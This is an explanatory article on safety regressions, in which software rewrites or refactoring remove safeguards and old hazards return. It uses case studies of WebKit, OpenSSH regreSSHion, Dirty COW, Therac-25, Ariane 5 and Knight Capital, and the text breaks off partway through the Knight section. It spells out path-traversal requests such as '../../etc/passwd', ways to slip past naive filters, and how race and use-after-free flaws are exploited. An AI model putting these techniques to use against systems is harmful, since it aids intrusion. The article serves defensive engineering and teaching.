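# Safety Regressions in System Rewrites: How Removed Safeguards Let Old Hazards Return Unnoticed

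## What is a safety regression?

A safety regression occurs when a change to a system removes a safeguard, making the hazard it controlled possible again. A safeguard is any check, limit, filter, interlock, monitor or trained behaviour meant to prevent harm. Examples include a line of code that rejects malformed requests, a switch that stops a machine from running with its cover open, and an AI model's learned habit of refusing certain instructions. Engineers can lose any of these by accident while tidying, replacing or moving a working system.

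A safety regression is the return of a hazard that a system used to control. Removing a safeguard does not by itself cause a regression, because the new design may prevent the harm in another way. A regression can also happen while the safeguard's code is still in the program, if a change somewhere else has stopped it from working. Comparing feature lists is therefore not enough to find a safety regression. Someone has to ask what can go wrong now that could not go wrong before the change.

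### The vocabulary

Much of the language comes from computer security, where the hazard is an attacker. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of such flaws, also require that the attack expose information, corrupt it, or make a product unavailable. Each catalogued vulnerability gets a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-6387, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw.

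The year in a CVE number is a poor guide to the flaw's age. It can be the year the flaw was first made public, the year its catalogue entry came out, or the year someone reserved the number. CVE-2024-6387 is a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. In *The regreSSHion Bug*, the security company Qualys traced it to an October 2020 change that revived a flaw from 2006.

A patch is a change that a software maker sends out to repair a problem. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *patch*, calls it a "repair job" and says it is not necessarily the best solution, since developers often find a better one for the next release. Patches are thus often temporary by design, and each time developers replace one, they may lose the fix it provided.

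Martin Fowler, the programmer who wrote the book *Refactoring*, defines refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". A safeguard has no visible effect until somebody does something dangerous, so a developer who watches only ordinary use can remove one and believe that behaviour has stayed the same. Removing it does change observable behaviour, so by Fowler's definition the change isn't refactoring, even if the developer intended it to be.

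A rewrite replaces code with new code meant to do the same job, often in another language or on another platform. A migration moves a running system, its data or its users to a different platform. If the old platform provided a safeguard that the new one lacks, a migration can cause a safety regression even if the program itself doesn't change.

A functional test checks that a system does what users ask of it. After a repair, developers run a confirmation test, which *The software testing technical terms*, by the testing company imbus, defines as a check that the failure does not recur. A regression test is an automated test that developers rerun after every change and that fails if an old fault returns. The same code can serve as both a confirmation test and a regression test if developers keep running it after the repair. *R076*, in NASA's software handbook, lists refactoring among the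 events that should trigger regression testing. It also warns of "happy path" testing, in which a team checks that the current features work but never retests what it verified earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose a website lets visitors download documents from a public folder, `/srv/public/`. When a visitor asks for `report.pdf`, the program joins that name to the folder's address and opens `/srv/public/report.pdf`.

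The weakness is in how the program joins the visitor's request to the folder path. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder". If a visitor asks for `../../etc/passwd`, the program builds the path `/srv/public/../../etc/passwd`. The operating system goes up two folders, out of the public area, and opens `/etc/passwd`, the file where Unix systems list their user accounts. This is called path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes nearly the same attack on a social network's profile pages. The mistake is common. The vulnerability database behind GCVE's *CWE-22* page held 15,997 records of it in 2026, though one flaw can have several records.

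One day an attacker downloads the account list this way. The developers respond with the kind of check that MITRE recommends, and the service now works in four steps:

1. Join the folder's address and the requested name.
2. Resolve the result, which means following every `../` to find the real location of the file.
3. Refuse the request unless that location is inside `/srv/public/`.
4. Send the file.

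The check works only after the code resolves the path, because until then every joined path begins with `/srv/public/`, including the attacker's. A developer who checked first and resolved afterwards would keep both pieces of code but have no safeguard.

Some years later, a new team rewrites the service in a more modern language. The team lists the service's functions as sending files, reporting missing ones, and handling large ones. The check is not on the list because it was added after an incident and nobody ever thought of it as a feature. The team builds everything on the list, and the old download tests all pass.

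| Request | Original service | After the fix | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | sends the file | sends the file | sends the file |
| `missing.pdf` | reports "not found" | reports "not found" | reports "not found" |
| `../../etc/passwd` | sends the account list | refuses | sends the account list |

Users notice no change, except perhaps faster downloads. Nobody types `../../etc/passwd` by accident, so customers see no errors and don't complain. But the service is open to the same attack as before the incident. Anyone who kept the old request, or who routinely tries path traversal on every site, gets the account list on the first attempt.

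The download tests were valid functional tests, and the service does work. But they lacked one regression test that sends the attacker's request and fails unless the service refuses it.

Developers can have a good reason not to write a test when they fix a security flaw. For *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) interviewed five developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. One explained that a test for a security fix in public code "will paint a target on the change", because attackers can read the test before users have installed the patch. It therefore makes sense to add the test later, but developers can forget to do so.

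Suppose instead that the new team had numbered every document and kept a fixed table matching each number to its file, a design MITRE also suggests. Visitors could then ask for document 12 but could no longer supply a path. The code would still lack the old check, but there would be no safety regression.

### Four cases that look alike

How the service came to be open matters for preventing a repeat, even though it makes no difference to the attacker who reads the account list. A measure that works against one cause can be useless against another.

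The rewritten download service is an example of a safety regression in the strict sense, because the developers had closed the hole for every request of that kind and a later change reopened it. The OpenSSH case is another. Regression tests are most useful in such cases, since the developers already know exactly which attack to replay. The CVE Program's rules contain no special provision for these regressions. The returning OpenSSH flaw received a new number, which does not show that the flaw had occurred before.

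An incomplete fix leaves a variant, meaning a flaw closely related to the one already reported. Suppose the developers had responded to the incident by deleting the first `../` from each request, a faulty repair that MITRE uses as an example. The attacker's original `../../etc/passwd` becomes `../etc/passwd`, which leads to `/srv/etc/passwd`, where there is no file, so the confirmation test passes. But an attacker who adds one more `../` still has the two needed to reach the account list after the first is deleted. Deleting every `../` also fails, because removing both from `.../...//` leaves `../`. The hole would never have closed, though a second break-in would make it look from the outside as if it had come back. Replaying the original attack would not have helped; the developers needed to understand the flaw better when they fixed it. The CVE Program lets whoever assigns the numbers decide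 whether such a variant gets a new number or keeps the old one.

A safeguard can also be missing because a new design omitted it. This happens if another company builds a file-sharing product from scratch and its designers never consider requests for files outside the public folder. The hazard may be well known elsewhere, but this product has no earlier version that controlled it and no past incident to turn into a test. Someone has to ask what could go wrong during the design work, before any incident occurs.

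A flaw with no earlier history is not a safety regression. Suppose the team adds a preview feature to the download service, and the preview code keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back to the system, which an attacker can exploit. The programmer has made a new mistake, but no safeguard has disappeared and no old hazard has returned.

The meaning of "regression" varies in the literature. Braz and colleagues use it for any vulnerability that a change introduces into software that did not have it before, which includes new mistakes as well as returning ones. They found 187 public cases at Mozilla. Bug fixes had introduced 78 of them, enhancements 77, and engineering tasks such as refactoring 28, with four unlabelled. These counts don't show how many cases were old flaws returning, because they are grouped by type of change, so it would be a mistake to cite 187 as a number of lost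 safeguards. The most common flaw among the 78 that came from bug fixes was the memory error just described. The main defences against new mistakes are careful review and tools that search for unknown flaws, but reviews often had not addressed security. Commenters raised the security effects of the fix in only five of the 72 bug reports behind those 78 vulnerabilities.

A borderline case that fits none of these descriptions well is a safeguard that exists in one environment but was never carried over to another. For example, the download website might keep its check while a second team builds a new route to the same files for a mobile app, with its own code and no check. Nobody undid the fix, which still works on the website. But this isn't quite an omission from a new design either, because the organisation already knew about the hazard and had a remedy for it.

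The borderline case becomes an ordinary safety regression if the company later closes the website and moves everyone to the app, because its users then lose a protection they used to have. A regression test attached to the website's code would not catch this, since that code never changed. Requiring someone to review a list of existing safeguards before adding any new way to access the files might catch it.

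### Chesterton's fence

Programmers who discuss the removal of old code often cite a principle from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. As The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* records, it comes from the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity" in Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer finds a fence across a road and announces, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for. (The popular one-line version, that one should never take down a fence before knowing why it went up, is an attribution that John F. Kennedy wrote in a notebook in 1945.)

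This is sound advice for someone about to delete a puzzling check, but it assumes they can work out why the check is there. In old code, the programmer who added it may have left, the incident report may be in a system the company has since shut down, and the code may have no comment. A programmer responding to the LessWrong forum post *Chesterton's Missing Fence* adds that some past choices were made for no reason, and that later programmers can't tell these from the considered ones. The programmer says that at their last workplace the usual explanation was that nobody had thought about it, and that following the principle there would have been a bad idea. A team that kept every line it couldn't explain would never finish cleaning up its code.

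The principle also depends on the reformer having seen the fence. Someone refactoring the download service would come across the check and have to decide what to do with it. The team that rewrote the service from a list of features may never have read the old code that contained the check.

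## How does a flaw that was fully fixed come back?

A team can lose a safeguard even without rewriting its software from a feature list. The developers of Safari, Apple's web browser, and of OpenSSH edited their existing code piece by piece. Each project properly fixed a known security hole, then reopened it years later while tidying up the code. Both change histories are public, so anyone can check which edits fixed and reopened each hole.

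### Safari

A browser constantly takes pieces of memory and gives them back. It can use reference counting to decide when to give a piece back. The program stores a count alongside each piece, adds one when another part of the program starts using it, and subtracts one when that part has finished. When the count reaches zero, the program frees the memory and can store something else there.

Programmers can also pass the memory's bare address, called a raw pointer, without changing the count. This is safe as long as another part of the program holds a counted reference while the pointer is in use. If the last counted reference disappears too early, the raw pointer is left pointing to memory the program has already freed, and using it is called a use-after-free. This often just crashes the program, but an attacker who controls what goes into the freed memory can sometimes take over the program.

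Maddie Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, traced one such flaw through nine years of changes to WebKit, the engine that displays pages in Safari. It concerns the list of visited pages behind the back button. A web page can attach some data to its current entry in that list and replace the data later. In 2013 the researcher Sergei Glazunov reported that this could go wrong in four steps:

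1. A page asked for the data on its current entry, and WebKit began unpacking it through a raw pointer. Only the entry itself held a counted reference, so the count was one.
2. The unpacking could set off a script belonging to the page.
3. That script replaced the entry's data. The count for the old data fell to zero, and WebKit freed it.
4. The script finished, and WebKit went on unpacking data that was no longer there.

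In February 2013, the developers fixed the flaw by making the functions that led to the unpacking hold their own counted references. In step 3, the count would now fall from two to one, so the data would stay in memory. They made the same change to `loadInSameDocument`, a function that moves the reader to another spot on the same page, although Glazunov had reported a different route to the flaw. They also stopped page scripts from running during unpacking and added a test that crashed the old version. In the commit message (the note attached to a recorded code change), they explained how the flaw worked. Stone considers the fix correct and complete.

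Two edits undid the fix. The first was part of an October 2016 commit meant to replace one way of reporting errors with another. The commit changed 40 files, adding 900 lines and deleting 1,225. It also made the function that supplies a history entry's data return a raw pointer instead of a counted one, which seems unrelated to error reporting. Stone struggled to explain this change and suspects the developer was tidying nearby code. This edit alone didn't bring the flaw back, because `loadInSameDocument` still took its own counted reference.

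A refactoring in December 2016 removed that protection. It changed 95 files, adding 1,336 lines and deleting 1,325, and made `loadInSameDocument` take a raw pointer. The developer explained in a note that "No one was passing ownership," meaning that no code that called the function was passing it a counted reference.

The function needed a counted reference because a script might discard the data while the function was still running, whatever the callers passed in. The note was only about what the callers passed in, so it didn't address that danger. It would still have looked right to someone reading the code that December. As far as Stone can reconstruct, every relevant call passed either nothing or the result of the function that had changed in October, but the calls had only looked like that for two months.

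The 2013 test did not detect the returned flaw. Stone ran it on the vulnerable version, hoping for a crash that would settle the investigation, but it did not crash. One reason is that the test requested the data directly, as in Glazunov's report, and never went through `loadInSameDocument`. The other is that extra hardening added to WebKit in 2013 stopped page scripts from running during unpacking. The test relied on such a script, so the hardening kept it from detecting that the counted references were gone.

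In the route that reopened, an event other than unpacking could run the page's script while WebKit was moving the reader to a new spot on the page, and that script could discard the data. Stone altered WebKit to flag every test that called `loadInSameDocument`, and 5 of the 80 tests in the history folder did. The existing tests therefore ran the vulnerable function, but never with a script discarding the data partway through.

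The flaw, now CVE-2022-22620, was open from December 2016 until early 2022. Stone dates the fix to January 2022 and Security Affairs' *Google expert detailed a 5-Year-Old flaw in Apple Safari* dates it to February, possibly because one refers to the code change and the other to the update users received. By then Apple knew of a report that attackers might already be using the flaw, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2022-22620* (2022), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database. Stone lists it among the flaws exploited in real attacks but doesn't know how long attackers had known about it. The main change in Apple's patch turned the raw pointer in `loadInSameDocument` back into a counted one, as the 2013 fix had.

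Stone calls the 2022 flaw a variant, since it was reached by a different route from the one in the original report. It is still a safety regression in the strict sense, because the 2013 fix had closed both routes.

### OpenSSH

An operating system can interrupt a running program with a signal to report an event, such as a timer running out. The part of the program that runs in response is called a signal handler. If someone connects to OpenSSH's server program, sshd, but doesn't log in within 120 seconds (the default limit), a timer signal starts a handler that ends the connection.

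Having that handler write a line in the log first would be natural but unsafe, because a signal can arrive at any moment, including when the program is halfway through updating its records of which memory is free. The records are wrong until the update finishes, which is harmless as long as nothing uses them before then. But the handler interrupts the update, and if it writes to the log, the logging code may need memory too and use the half-updated records. The server may then hang or crash, or an attacker who times their messages well may be able to exploit the incorrect records to run their own commands. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two things happens first.

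Mark Dowd reported the flaw, CVE-2006-5051, in 2006. OpenSSH's developers had apparently been uneasy about the signal handler already. The patch from OpenBSD (2006), the operating system they write OpenSSH for, deletes a comment there that reads "no idea how fix this signal handler". In its place, the patch adds a function called `sigdie`, which logs the timeout and exits immediately without the usual clean-up.

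Logging was acceptable on OpenBSD, which had had a safer logging routine since 2001. Linux and other systems use a separate edition, Portable OpenSSH, and there the function needed one more thing. In outline it looked like this:

```
sigdie:
    #ifdef DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND
        write the message to the log
    #endif
    quit at once
```

The `#ifdef` line makes the compiler omit the logging unless someone has declared that logging is safe inside a signal handler on that system. The safeguard on Linux was therefore that `sigdie` did nothing except quit.

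The line was easy to omit. Debian's *sigdie must not be called from a signal handler context* (2008), a bug report on the Linux distribution's own patched package, shows the function without the condition, exactly as it stood on OpenBSD. Someone had copied the fix but left out the part that made it work on Linux. The catalogue lists this faulty repair separately, as CVE-2008-4109.

The main edition kept the condition until 16 October 2020, when OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (djm) reorganised the logging code. Miller wrote in *revised log infrastructure for OpenSSH* (2020) that the change was meant to give the logging functions the file name and line number of the code that called them, so that administrators could turn on detailed logging for selected parts of the program. Another developer approved the commit, which changed seven files, with 153 insertions and 132 deletions. It removed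 `sigdie` along with the rest of the old logging functions and put a new version about 250 lines further down the same file, without an `#ifdef`.

The mistake would have been hard to spot in review. The old function and the new one were far apart, in a long run of near-identical functions that were interchangeable. The commit kept `sigdie` as an alias for the new function, so the signal handler's code could stay as it was, and its file was not among the seven that the commit changed. A reviewer who read every changed line would not have seen the handler, the one place where the change was dangerous.

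Miller may not have seen the condition either. The commit message marks the change as coming from OpenBSD's own source code, and OpenBSD's history shows it as the first of several logging edits over three days. OpenBSD's version of `sigdie` had no condition in 2006 and didn't need one. If that was still true in 2020, the new function was safe in OpenBSD, where Miller wrote it, and became unsafe only when it replaced the portable version. This is a guess from the records. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), the advisory that revealed the flaw, says only that the removal was accidental.

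Many accounts get the dates slightly wrong. Qualys wrote that the regression arrived "in October 2020 (OpenSSH 8.5p1)", which is easy to read as a release date, but October is when Miller committed the change. Version 8.5 came out on 3 March 2021, according to its release notes (OpenSSH, 2021). People running released versions were therefore exposed for about three years and four months, until version 9.8 came out on 1 July 2024. The developers understood the general danger, because in the same release that reintroduced this flaw they removed a debugging message from a different signal handler that, according to the 8.5 notes, could make the server hang.

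| Portable OpenSSH version | Timeout handler on Linux |
|---|---|
| before 4.4p1 | vulnerable, unless patched separately |
| 4.4p1 to 8.4p1 | safe |
| 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 | vulnerable again |
| 9.8p1 | safe |

Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) is the usual source for the scale of the exposure. Qualys searched public scanning services and found more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. Among its own customers, it counted about 700,000 vulnerable internet-facing installations, or 31% of all their internet-facing OpenSSH installations. A successful attacker would gain complete control of the machine without a password.

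These figures count the servers that had the flaw, but breaking into one was slow. The OpenSSH release notes (2024) give an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections under laboratory conditions, and by then Qualys had succeeded only on 32-bit Linux systems. The developers believed an attack on 64-bit systems was possible, but nobody had demonstrated one.

### A crash that almost exposed the flaw

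The first symptom appeared within three weeks of the release. Harnett (2021) reported in *sshd dumps core after authentication timeout* that the new version sometimes crashed when a login timed out, and that the crash was easy to reproduce by leaving a client waiting at the password prompt. The trace attached to the report shows the timeout handler writing to the log.

For protection, sshd splits into a parent process with full control of the machine and a restricted child process that handles whoever is trying to log in. The crashes happened when the child tried to reopen the log, which its restrictions forbid, and the operating system killed it. Miller prepared a patch that stopped the child from logging. "I still don't understand why this condition did not exist previously," Miller (2021) wrote in the bug record, and asked a colleague whether a different change could have triggered it.

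A week later Miller closed the bug as fixed. The patch did stop the crashes. In the discussion under Arch Linux's *core dump if sshd can't log*, a maintainer noted in September 2021 that the distribution's servers had stopped crashing after version 8.7. But the patch was a workaround. The parent process was still logging from inside its handler, with full privileges, and the crashes had been the only symptom leading anyone to the fault.

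Three years later Solar Designer (2024), in *CVE-2024-6387*, came across Miller's question while reviewing Qualys's findings and guessed that the lost condition was the answer, which Qualys confirmed. The 2021 patch also introduced a problem by replacing the child's logging with a clean-up function that was not designed for use in signal handlers. This was probably harmless in OpenSSH's own code, but Red Hat had added auditing code to that function for its version of Linux, and the new code freed memory, which created another vulnerability, CVE-2024-6409. OpenSSH's developers had already removed the call to this function in February 2022 while simplifying the handler, without knowing that it was a security problem.

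In 2024, the developers fixed this by moving the logging from the signal handler to another process, where it can't interrupt anything. That design has no `#ifdef` that someone could delete by mistake. For people who couldn't upgrade, Miller's *OpenSSH 9.8 released* (2024) offered a minimal patch that put a conditional line back around the logging, under a new name.

Version 9.8 also fixed a smaller regression, in which the old safeguard stopped working although nobody had deleted it. Someone watching an encrypted connection can learn a little about a password from the timing of the keystrokes. OpenSSH's server had long sent fake replies while a user typed a password, so that an observer couldn't tell that the characters weren't appearing on screen. Version 9.5 added a second, broader protection for keystroke timing, but a logic error in it made both protections ineffective. According to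 the release notes, the old safeguard dates from version 2.9.9. In a message published by Openwall (2024), one of the safeguard's designers traces it to 2.5.0 and calls the bug a "reintroduction" of the issue.

### Dirty COW

In Linux, one developer withdrew a fix on purpose. Linux programs can share a single copy of data in memory until one of them tries to change it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then makes a private copy for that program, a technique called copy-on-write. Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a race condition in this step that let users change data they had permission only to read.

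Torvalds calls it "an ancient bug" in *mm*, the commit message for the eventual repair, and says he had tried to fix it, "badly", eleven years earlier. Another commit then undid that fix because it caused problems on s390, IBM's mainframe platform. This is a weaker example of a complete fix coming undone than the other two, since Torvalds says his first fix was poor.

Withdrawing the fix may well have seemed reasonable, since it was causing actual trouble on s390 while the race was "purely theoretical" at the time. Later changes that let the kernel's memory management handle heavier loads also made the race easier to trigger. Kernel version 3.9 included a change that removed the s390 problem, but nobody seems to have reinstated the protection until October 2016, the date on the copy of the message kept by LEDE, a Linux project for routers.

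### What the developers knew

The developer who withdrew the Linux fix knew that it was a fix and why it had to be removed. In Safari, the developer of the December change saw that the function took a counted reference, looked for a reason, and found none in the calling code. The reason was in the 2013 commit message, two steps further back in that line's history than the edit Stone started from. This developer roughly followed Chesterton's principle, but an earlier clean-up had made the answer misleading.

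The name of the condition in OpenSSH was almost enough to explain its purpose, since it is short for "do the logging if it is safe in a signal handler". Anyone who had stopped to read it would probably have kept it. The commit message gives no sign that anyone did stop, and Miller's bafflement six months later suggests that no one had.

Most of these changes were reasonable on their own. Giving administrators better control over logging is useful, and removing a counted reference that no caller supplies or stopping a process from crashing is routine maintenance. The October 2016 change to Safari is the hardest to defend, because it had no stated purpose and was part of a commit about something else, but it was harmless until December. Each developer compared the code with the version just before the edit. Someone would have had to compare Safari's code with the 2013 version to see the danger.

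### Was testing the lesson?

Qualys concluded that the OpenSSH case shows "the crucial role of thorough regression testing". Stone was less sure about Safari: "There's no easy answer for what should have been done differently." In 2013, the developers had patched the route that Glazunov reported and others that nobody had reported, explained their work in writing, added further hardening and supplied a test. Stone points to working conditions, saying that reviewers have too little time and that companies give little credit for refactoring or security work. Stone also thinks it "untenable" to expect anyone to grasp the security effect of every change in commits as large as those two.

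The Safari case supports Stone's view over Qualys's. WebKit already had the kind of regression test that Qualys recommends, and it kept passing for five years after the flaw returned. The developers could have written a better test that checked separately each route closed by the 2013 fix, but they would have had to devise an attack through `loadInSameDocument` that nobody had yet reported. Stone and Glazunov needed some investigation to find one in 2022, even though they already knew that the function was vulnerable.

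Qualys's advice fits OpenSSH better, though replaying the attack would have been an impractical test, since Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to win the race once. On Linux, the handler quit without logging anything from 4.4p1 to 8.4p1, then began logging the timeout in 8.5p1. To an administrator, this probably looked like a small improvement. A simpler test that let a login expire and failed if the handler logged the timeout would have caught the change on its first run.

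OpenSSH had a regression suite, and Miller's *Call for testing* (2021) asked users to run it before 8.5p1 came out, but evidently none of its tests covered this flaw. A test may also cover less than its name suggests. For example, the 9.8 release notes mention a fix to a test that had repeatedly checked the same encryption setting instead of trying them all.

Giving reviewers more time, as Stone asks, might have helped less with OpenSSH than with Safari. Miller's commit was a small fraction of the size of the Safari ones, and a second developer approved it. That reviewer needed a reason to open a file that the commit hadn't changed.

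Neither remedy fits Dirty COW very well. A regression test would have failed as soon as the developers withdrew the fix, but they would have known why and switched the test off. They needed a reminder, attached to the s390 problem, to put the protection back once somebody had solved that problem.

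## Why do designers leave out a safeguard that turns out to be needed?

The developers of Safari and OpenSSH repaired a known flaw and later lost the repair. But a change can also release a fault that nobody ever repaired, because nobody knew it existed. A masked hazard is a fault that is present but harmless because some other part of the system contains it. As long as the containment works, the system has a good safety record, and the record misleads its designers. They may conclude that the faulty part is reliable and reuse it elsewhere, or that the part containing the fault is no longer worth its cost. (Anthropic, the AI company, exposed a hidden fault in 2025 when it removed a workaround.)

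Three well-documented accidents began with a masked hazard, and no one undid a fix in any of them. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, left out safeguards that their earlier machines had. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket relied on an assumption that was true only of the previous rocket. Programmers at Knight Capital, a trading firm, disconnected a safeguard from old code that they did not expect to run again.

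### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated. Leveson and Turner wrote the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files, but they could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

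The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to make X-rays, then passed them through a filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

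AECL had developed two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company called CGR. Both were based on older models that worked without a computer. The companies added a computer for convenience and kept the hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if something is wrong. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks. But it reused software from both earlier machines, adapting the Therac-6 program and borrowing Therac-20 routines for the electron treatments.

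Leveson and Turner don't have AECL's own reasons for this choice. They say companies were increasingly deciding that interlocks weren't worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis suggests that trust in software was at least part of the reason. In it, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining where the number came from.

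The reused software contained a fault that depended on how fast the operator typed:

1. The operator entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, which was easy to do because most treatments used them, and went on to the end of the form.
2. The program chose beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the end of the form.
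4. One part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The part that controlled the beam missed it, because a programming error made it stop looking for corrections early in the eight seconds.
5. The screen showed the corrected treatment and the message "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam.

The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. Ever since a radiation therapy school in Chicago acquired its Therac-20, the machine's fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented and found that certain ways of correcting the form blew the fuses. The Therac-20's independent circuits were preventing the beam from turning on. Its users had considered the blown fuses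 only a nuisance, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

The designers therefore dropped the interlocks without knowing what the interlocks had been catching. If AECL had investigated why fuses blew on the Therac-20, it might have found the fault before any patient was hurt.

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time). The doses below are estimates, because the dose varied greatly between machines when hospitals re-created the faults.

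| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | one or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown | needed skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | paralysis; died of complications after five months |
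| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 | died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died of complications in April |

Only the two Tyler accidents are known to have come from the old Therac-20 typing fault. The second Yakima accident happened because the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter read zero. The counter went up by one each time a setup routine ran, but it could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th run. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments. Nobody has established what caused the first three of the six overdoses, though Leveson and Turner think the one at Hamilton was probably caused by a software error too. Both known faults occurred in a machine with no independent device to protect the patient from a software error.

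### AECL's first responses

The physicist at the Marietta hospital asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers said this was impossible. After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL admitted in its final report on the accident that it could only suspect the cause.

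This claim made the next overdose harder to recognise. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns, the staff considered chemotherapy and the wires in the patient's heating pad as possible causes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement. AECL also wrote to the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

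After the first Tyler accident, AECL again said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found no electrical fault and resumed treatments on 7 April 1986. The second Tyler patient received a fatal dose four days later.

In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November. AECL did not install one. After the Tyler accidents, it first told hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the switch, so that operators couldn't go back to correct the form. The final repair plan of 1987 added the kind of protection that AECL had left out: interlocks on the turntable and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse.

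Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson's *The Therac-25* reported that designers still often replaced standard hardware backups with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Europe's new rocket, Ariane 5, broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) cites media reports that put the loss at half a billion dollars. The Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is moving and which way it points. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

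The software converted a number from a large format into a smaller one that could hold nothing above 32,767. If the number was too big, the conversion failed and the unit's computer shut down. The programmers found seven variables that could cause this failure and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed those values were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

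One of the three, called horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. On Ariane 4 it could not come near the limit while the calculation was running. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the accident followed within seconds:

1. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the value became too large in the backup unit, which shut down.
2. The active unit ran identical software and failed about a twentieth of a second later.
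3. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow and broke apart.

The calculation aligned the unit with the ground before lift-off and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for some time after the planned lift-off so that they could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need this option. The Board says that the engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

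Chesterton's fence is the principle of finding out what something is for before removing it. Anyone who had asked what the alignment function was for would have learned that it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and could have switched it off then.

Shutting down the unit after an error was itself meant as a safeguard. Engineers in the Ariane programme mainly planned for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down a broken unit and use the spare. Switching to the spare doesn't help when both units have the same design error. According to the Board, the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

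The conversion was unprotected on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so Ariane 5 did not lose a safeguard. The fault did no harm on Ariane 4 because that rocket gained speed more slowly. Nobody designed Ariane 4's flight path to contain the fault, so the path would not have appeared on any list of safeguards to carry over.

Jézéquel and Meyer say that the original analysis was right for Ariane 4 but no longer held for Ariane 5. The Board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to work out how the unprotected variables would behave. It also found that the designers had not fully understood what values horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The conclusion was true of Ariane 4, but the engineers may never have established why, which would have made it harder to notice when it stopped being true.

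### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described Knight's accident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router was a program that took a customer's order and, where necessary, split it into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It had once included a function called Power Peg. As the small orders went through, a counter added up the shares traded and told Power Peg to stop when it had filled the customer's order. The counter was the safeguard, and it took several changes over nine years to turn its loss into an accident:

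- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that they could use it for something else. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop. Nobody retested it.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.
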